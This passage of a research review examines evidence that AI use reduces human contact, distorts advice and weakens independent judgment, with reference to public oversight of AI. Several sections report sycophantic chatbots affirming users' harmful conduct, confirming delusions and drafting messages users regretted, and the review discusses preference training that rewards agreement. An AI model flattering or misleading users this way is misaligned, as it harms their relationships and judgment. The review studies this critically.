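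About 84% of these participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI can therefore displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. Many practical questions used to involve another person, and when participants could not ask a chatbot, some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Such requests often give people a reason to talk. Displacement could therefore affect nearly everyone who uses AI regularly, not just the minority who confide in it.

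How much of the effect works this way is less certain. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Another 19% described seeking out more interaction, and 9% credited having more free time or spending less of it on their devices. Giving up almost any screen activity might bring that last benefit, and experiments in which people quit social media have had similar results. In the largest group of answers, 42%, people reported little or no change.

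Participants knew they were giving up AI, and those who managed it for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, against less than $6 for the control group, so some may have looked harder for benefits. The result for loneliness is only just statistically significant. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than out of the two-week group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this. Because the trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, it probably left out those most attached to it. However, about a fifth of those who finished the two-week condition had used AI at some point when they shouldn't have, which would tend to make the effect look smaller.

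Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had abstained for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no reliable difference. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer also benefited more from stopping, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. This pattern fits better with people gradually losing the habit of asking one another for things than with AI simply taking up time they would have spent with friends. If lost time were the explanation, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most.

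Giving up AI doesn't exactly reverse the effects of taking it up. People who suddenly lose a useful tool may turn to friends more than they did before they had it, and those friends may tire of this by the third month. The trial therefore shows that AI use was reducing these users' contact with other people to some extent, but not how much contact they had lost since they started using it.

### Advice that makes friends seem like harder work

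People might also see their friends as often as before but value the time less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five experiments with 3,075 people. Participants valued understanding and reassurance far more from people close to them than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. Yet other participants who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI rated it well above a neutral one on understanding and reassurance, and no higher on information. Sycophancy thus lets AI compete with friends in providing the understanding and reassurance that people most want from them.

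The longest of the experiments followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o or to no AI. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning, the neutral version set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned users' views. Participants assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support could do some harm. The group without AI only answered surveys at the start and end.

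Each week, people rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned AI and to close friends and family. They generally favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the group with a sycophantic AI than in the group with a neutral one. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take problems to the AI as to friends and family.

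| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI (standard deviations) | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI rather than close people for advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
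| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

*Results of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.*

Over three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but enjoyed it slightly less, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70. This is probably because other people compared less favorably with the sycophantic AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group that margin was only 0.13. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Over a longer period, that feeling could lead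 people to contact friends less.

The result for satisfaction is weaker than the paper's title implies. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, and three of their four main outcomes did not differ between the two groups. Their main comparisons are with a neutral AI, not with the group that had no AI. The trial therefore isolates the effect of flattery, but it doesn't establish that people who take their problems to an AI end up less satisfied with their friends than people who don't. This distinction may matter less in practice because truly neutral assistants are rare. The researchers had to add a second step to remove approving language from the neutral model's replies. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk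 to.

An ordinary chatbot can shift people's preferences in the same way. The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also assigned participants different topics to discuss with ChatGPT. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people who discussed personal matters for five minutes a day, the preference for a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among people who could talk about anything, and preferences barely moved among those who kept to impersonal topics.

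Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, in which a good experience with one confidant makes a person more likely to return to that confidant and less likely to try others. The figures are stated preferences, which may not match what people do. Part of the change may also be sensible learning, if people found that the AI was better at this than they had assumed. Still, the contrast between topics helps explain the abstention trial. People who ask AI only practical questions may lose some everyday contact without coming to prefer AI's company. Their preference about whom to confide in seems to change only if they confide in AI.

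### Quarrels that nobody mends

Close relationships also depend on people's willingness to admit fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or other harm. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In these cases, readers had agreed that the writer had behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

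Sycophantic affirmation can be hard to recognize. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money. Participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective.

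Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. The earlier version of the paper gives the size of the effects in two of them. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their own behavior. In the other, 804 people read about an invented dispute, and the first difference was roughly twice as large and the second roughly three times as large. The smaller figures are a better guide to real life, where people already have views about their own quarrels.

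One possible explanation is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about that person's point of view. A man who asks a sycophantic AI about an argument with his sister, for example, would hear a lot about his own feelings and little about hers.

The experiments recorded what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later apologized. In the invented disputes, the non-sycophantic AI told people that they were in the wrong, so some of the difference between the groups may be the benefit of criticism rather than damage from flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found support for this possibility when they compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They asked different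 questions from Cheng and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other, but people who talk to a sycophantic AI may mainly be missing out on criticism.

Chatbot users might have got that pushback from some people but not from others. Cheng and colleagues took their human advice from columnists and popular Reddit replies, whose writers had no friendship to protect. Close friends, like chatbots, often take a person's side. People who use a chatbot instead of asking a candid friend lose an honest critic, but they may lose little if they would otherwise have asked nobody, or a friend who would have taken their side.

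### Whether companions relieve loneliness or cause it

Trials of companion chatbots have found less harm than might be expected from trials of general assistants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to text with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, a score based on questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community. The groups also did not differ detectably in how they thought the daily activity had affected their relationships.

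After one and two weeks, Replika users did report a stronger desire for social connection than people playing word games, at about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference was gone by the third week. Participants were asked whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so the rise could mean that the chatbot made them want human company or that it left a need unmet. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores did not support this.

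The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With fewer than 80 people per group, it would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. That threshold is over four times the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, so the trial's null result is compatible with theirs. The larger trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of a warmer AI on people's social health after a month. It is better evidence that AI companionship does not greatly harm the average adult over a few weeks.

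*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness over shorter periods. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), this worked better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand. Fortune (2026) reports on a much larger experiment, in which the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with chatbots left people lonelier, even though they thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human.

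Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people would otherwise have been doing. Talking to a chatbot compares well with watching videos but badly with texting another person, so its long-run effect on loneliness should depend on which of those it replaces. A trial that assigns people ten minutes of chat a day largely determines what the chat replaces, instead of leaving that choice to participants.

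### Who turns to AI in the first place

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials do, but they leave open which way the cause runs. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Whether chatbot use or loneliness tended to change first depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but people who used chatbots more did not reliably feel less connected later.

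In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn suggests that loneliness may drive people to AI, which may then make them lonelier. That is plausible, but timing alone cannot show that AI use caused the added loneliness. Someone whose marriage is slowly failing might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel much lonelier by autumn, but would have felt just as lonely without it. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

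Research on Character.AI has the same problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 of its American users once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. These users had lower well-being than the others, especially if they chatted intensively or disclosed a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives to call on were more likely to be in this group. However, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents the research as a sign that companions may cause harm, but a one-time survey fits equally well with unhappy and isolated people looking for company.

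A later study by much the same team, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The correlations between chatbot use and time with others were modest, between −0.14 and −0.17, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

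This study is the closest to a year-long test of displacement, but the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use. They therefore can't tell whether chatbot use had reduced the time participants spent with others or whether that time had always been limited. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, after controlling for earlier well-being and current use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, mainly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The heaviest users were among the least likely to return, so the study provides the least evidence about the people for whom displacement would matter most.

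Distrust of other people may draw users to AI, as loneliness does. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 factual, emotional and moral situations. The choices were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults most often (35% of the time) and AI next (28%). They favored AI for facts, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral questions. Students who had reported less trust in peers, adults and priests were more likely to choose AI. The paper calls this deferred trust, in which people who doubt the human sources available to them rely instead on a machine that seems more neutral or competent.

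The study is exploratory, and its 55 students, mostly women of about 19, are a small sample for the flexible machine-learning models used to find the pattern. It measured trust only once, so it could not test whether trust changed. Doubting a priest's advice is also different from expecting strangers to cheat. But if the pattern holds more widely, distrust of people may be a cause of heavy AI use as well as a possible result.

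### The missing measurement

No known study measures generalized trust before and after people use AI. Zhao and colleagues list loneliness, social support, satisfaction with social life and the number of people seen among their outcomes, but not trust in people. The well-being scale in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues covers belonging and support, but not trust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companions could erode trust, citing the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. They add that when a person confides in an AI instead of a friend, the friend also loses a conversation, so the damage could spread to people who never use a companion. This hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has tested it yet.

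Researchers often measure trust in the AI rather than trust between people. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) uses a version of the trust game, a standard economics experiment, with an AI as the partner. The participant starts with 100 points and decides how many to send to the AI. The experimenter triples that amount, and the AI returns some share of it. Participants who send more gain more if the AI returns a fair share and lose more if it keeps most of the points, so the amount sent measures their trust in it. Participants also said whether they would trust the AI more than they would trust other humans, but a yes could reflect a high opinion of the AI or a low opinion of people. Having participants play the game with a human stranger before and after several months of using AI would come much closer to testing whether AI use weakens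 trust between people.

AI can also lower trust between people without anyone confiding in it. *Social Media Clones* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which people distrusted Airbnb profiles they believed an AI had written, and thought less of email writers once they learned that AI had helped. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was making decisions for the other player, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was.

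People who have never used a chatbot could lose trust in this way. This loss of trust may be closer to a loss of generalized trust than anything in the research on companions, because it concerns strangers and what they write. However, it would not count as relational harm, since the person affected need not rely on AI. The experiments also tested trust in particular partners and writers, and people who doubt one suspicious email do not necessarily trust people in general less.

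The effect on trust can therefore only be estimated indirectly. Guingrich and Graziano note that chronically lonely people may distrust others more, so AI might reduce trust by making people lonelier. If, for illustration, each standard deviation of added loneliness lowers generalized trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and AI use adds 0.10 standard deviations of loneliness, as the abstention trial implies, trust would fall by 0.03 standard deviations. In a country where a third of adults say that most people can be trusted, that share would drop by about one percentage point, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to distinguish from chance. The true figure could be larger if the effect builds up over years, or zero if loneliness does not reduce trust. A one-point drop would be enough for the weak reading of the argument, in which AI is only a minor cause of worse oversight, but the strong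 reading would need a far larger drop or another way for AI to weaken oversight.

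## Whether taking advice from AI weakens independent judgment

The third step of the chain is that AI might make people worse at judging things for themselves. This could happen even if AI left their friendships and their trust in strangers intact. People who say that AI weakens judgment may mean any of three things.

Taking advice from AI can involve deference, deskilling or a loss of discernment. Deference means following someone who knows more. Most people defer to pharmacists, and they usually make better decisions as a result. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, as when drivers who rely on satellite navigation forget how to read a map. A person who loses discernment can no longer tell when a source deserves to be followed, so they accept bad advice as readily as good.

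Relying on AI advice clearly harms oversight only if people lose discernment, the ability to notice when an AI misleads them and turn to other sources. Citizens don't have to be better than an AI at chemistry or accounting to help restrain it, but enough of them need this ability. A society that deferred to AI on most questions but reliably caught its failures could oversee it well. Losing other skills matters mainly when people need them to check the AI's work. Someone who can no longer read a balance sheet, for example, can't tell that an AI has misread one. Researchers have measured skills more often than discernment, so much of the evidence bears on oversight only indirectly.

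### How advice can distort a decision

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

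Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might distort her value judgment if she knows and cares about the species, but the conversation pressures her, without her noticing, to put economic needs first. Even if her beliefs and values are unaffected, it might distort her action if she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, and the comment misstates her position. Each error could also run the other way, toward protecting land that she would have been happy to see developed.

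The three distortions would affect a public decision differently. A neighbor could correct the false belief with a photograph. The borrowed value judgment is harder to detect because no photograph would reveal it. The misleading comment leaves the woman's own judgment intact but misleads officials about what residents want.

On this definition, people can lose a skill or defer to others without being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who has GPS but forgets how to navigate by the stars still has full control over where the ship goes. Losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

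The definition is hard to apply to values. People also change their minds for good reasons, and a conversation record rarely shows whether someone was persuaded or worn down, or what they did next.

### A week of conversations

For that reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, not whether it happened. They compare this to seeing a doctor. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and explains the illness, so the potential for distortion is high, but harm follows only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interest.

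Researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for distortion of the user's beliefs, values and actions. The ratings for beliefs depend largely on what the AI did. In a severe case, it confirmed a delusion or presented made-up information as fact. The ratings for values and actions depend more on how much the user left to the AI, so a person who asked about every decision and received excellent advice could still count as a severe case.

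Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. The rates of severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions were lower, but still above 0.01%. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

A small rate can still produce many cases. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 0.076% of them are severe cases, that is 76,000 a day, or nearly 28 million a year. The number of people affected depends on how these cases are distributed. If they were spread evenly among users who each had three conversations a day, each user would have slightly under one a year. If they all happened to 1% of those users, each of those people would have more than one a week. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their data can't show which is closer to the truth.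 Occasional severe cases spread across all users would probably do little to public judgment, but constant reinforcement could detach a small group from reality.

The AI usually endorsed a false belief the user already suspected was true, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented one itself. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Most of these conversations escalated, as the user built on each endorsement and came back for another. In conversations about values, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In conversations about actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users rarely pushed back on what the AI told them.

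The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The 8% includes moderate cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-in-a-thousand figure. The differences between topics suggest that people who confide in AI about their private lives encounter the problem more often than people who use it for work.

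Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, which people may not recognize in themselves for years.

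The figures are approximate. Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so the severe rates could be quite inaccurate. Claude models also rated other Claude models' replies, and may have missed the same problems those models miss. Other companies' chatbots may have higher or lower rates.

### A rise with several explanations

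Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release, so the new models may not have caused it. Users also raised risky topics more often as the year went on, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too.

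Feedback data can't establish the cause because users choose whether to rate a conversation, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 (4%) are worrying and 400 are complaints about code that didn't work. If a better model prevents those 400 complaints and no other ratings replace them, the worrying share rises to 6.7%, even though there are still only 40 worrying conversations. Users may also have become more willing to disclose personal troubles as they grew used to the product.

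### What a thumbs-up rewards

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, regardless of the kind. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false, but lower ratings when they had acted on advice and regretted it. People can mark down advice they know went wrong, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right.

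The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. A person in crisis may have been grateful for the patience rather than the bad advice. Still, if users disliked this behavior at the time, their ratings should have been lower.

Approval ratings matter because developers have long used them in training. Developers ask people to rate replies or choose between two, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Suppose a man asks whether his boss is plotting against him, and people prefer "yes, clearly" to "what else might explain it?" The preference model would learn to score agreement higher, and training would make the chatbot agree more often, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A rating given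 today also can't reflect later outcomes, such as whether the man still has his job in a month.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, had this flaw. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps whichever of *N* replies the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards, so the share of disempowering replies should have risen with *N* if the model rewarded them and fallen if it penalized them.

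The share changed little, so this preference model neither amplified the problem, as training directly on users' ratings might have, nor corrected it. The result is uncertain because the AI that judged the replies sometimes classified otherwise identical advice differently just because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". Developers also train chatbots on more than human ratings, including written principles. The evidence therefore shows that relying on raw approval can reward the wrong replies, but not that this caused Claude's behavior.

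### Following a wrong answer

Conversation records show what people ask for, but researchers usually don't know the right answer to a user's question. In experiments, they can use questions with known answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading from what they call cognitive surrender. In offloading, a person uses a tool for one part of a mental task and keeps control of the rest, as when a couple use a calculator to add up the costs of a house. In surrender, a person adopts the tool's conclusion with little scrutiny, as when the couple ask an AI whether they can afford the house and go with its answer. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the machine is better at the task.

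Researchers gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The participants did not know that the researchers had set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

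People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77 out of 100 compared with 65), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

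These figures also show why following an AI can be reasonable. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and people use it in the same way whatever *p* is, their expected accuracy is

0.315*p*′ + 0.710*p*, where *p*′ = 1 − *p*

This exceeds the 0.458 that people managed alone whenever *p* is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would have helped slightly on average, partly because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answers without it. One that was right 95% of the time would have raised accuracy to 69%, but people would still have got fewer than a third of the puzzles right when it was wrong. Good average results can therefore hide poor judgment in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases oversight depends on.

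In the third experiment, discernment improved when people had a reason to be careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| Among people who consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it was right | 88% | 92% |
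| Followed it when it was wrong | 80% | 58% |
| Difference | 8 points | 34 points |

*Results of the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, rounded.*

Even with bonuses and feedback, people got only 46% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

The experiments show that many people fail to notice a chatbot's mistakes, but Shaw and Nave did not test the same people before and after months of AI use, so the results do not show whether using chatbots made them worse at noticing. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to, but these differences may have existed before they used chatbots.

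Doctors sometimes trust AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These doctors would have done better to defer more. In another trial in the review, erroneous AI advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in how AI works. People can therefore trust AI too little on one task and too much on another, and general advice to be more skeptical would fix only the second error.

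### After the AI is gone

Testing people after the AI is taken away shows whether it has affected their own abilities. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant got 57% right and skipped 20%, while those who had worked unaided got 74% right and skipped 11%.

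Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved too few of the first 12 problems, which removed weak students from the unaided group but not from the group that could copy the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they corrected this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with 71% correct after AI use and 77% without it, and the gap in skipping was no longer reliable. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, 76% of answers were correct after AI use and 89% without it, and the AI group again skipped more questions.

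How people had used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers later got 65% right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. People who had the assistant and ignored it did best, at 89%, which suggests that differences between the people also affected the results.

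These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. People who copied answers missed a chance to practice, so some of the gap is probably due to skills they never learned rather than skills they lost. Some may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant, and they had little reason to keep trying because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

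A study of colonoscopy compared how experienced doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, still performed some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

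If the AI caused that drop, about six more patients in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma. But the study was not randomized, and the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed somewhat in sex and sedation rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 afterward, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou describes an earlier experiment in which people's eyes traveled less across the image when the AI was on. Doctors used to waiting for the system to mark a spot might search less actively when it was off.

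A larger trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used one, and after it was withdrawn. The doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across in 29.7% of procedures before and 30.0% after. Six did worse afterward, five did better and two stayed about the same.

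| Study | Task, without AI | No earlier AI use | After AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Solving fractions | 74% | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solving fractions | 77% | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% |
| Budzyń and colleagues, in Zhou | Finding adenomas | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Finding larger polyps | 29.7% | 30.0% |

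The two colonoscopy studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in the Polish study may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss among the less experienced doctors, because they were still gaining experience throughout and some of them performed few procedures in the last phase.

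If the drop is temporary, that would be better for individuals than for oversight, because most people who take advice from AI will keep using it, as the Polish doctors did, and won't have a long break to recover.

### Help that preserves skill

AI can also teach people. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found larger polyps in 32% of procedures before they had the AI and 40% while they used it. Their rate afterward was 36%, which was not reliably better than at the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI system later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. That study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so differences between the individuals could explain the result.

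In schools, the design of the tool seems to make a difference. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who gave high school students GPT-4 for math practice. The students did worse on later work when they didn't have it, but a tutoring version that guided them through problems reduced the loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and how much they retained, and that the pattern depended on their age and whether anyone supervised them. Calculators and search engines had not caused a similar decline, which the paper attributes to students still having to do the reasoning.

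The same principle might protect adults if, for example, they wrote down their own answer before asking the AI. Sánchez recommends that doctors form a hypothesis first and treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence, but says nobody has yet demonstrated the benefit. The success of the participants who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests a benefit, though they chose to ask for hints.

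People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether AI is helping their judgment. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many said that AI helped them think more clearly, understand their emotions or deal with other people. One woman credited it with helping her escape a religious cult. These benefits may be real, and some were concrete, such as a better-paid job. But Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident when half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so feeling clearer doesn't show that a person is thinking better.

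### From puzzles to public questions

None of these experiments tested whether people who rely on AI become worse at judging public questions. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but their participants spent only fifteen minutes on fractions, a very different task from deciding whether an AI company's safety claims are credible.

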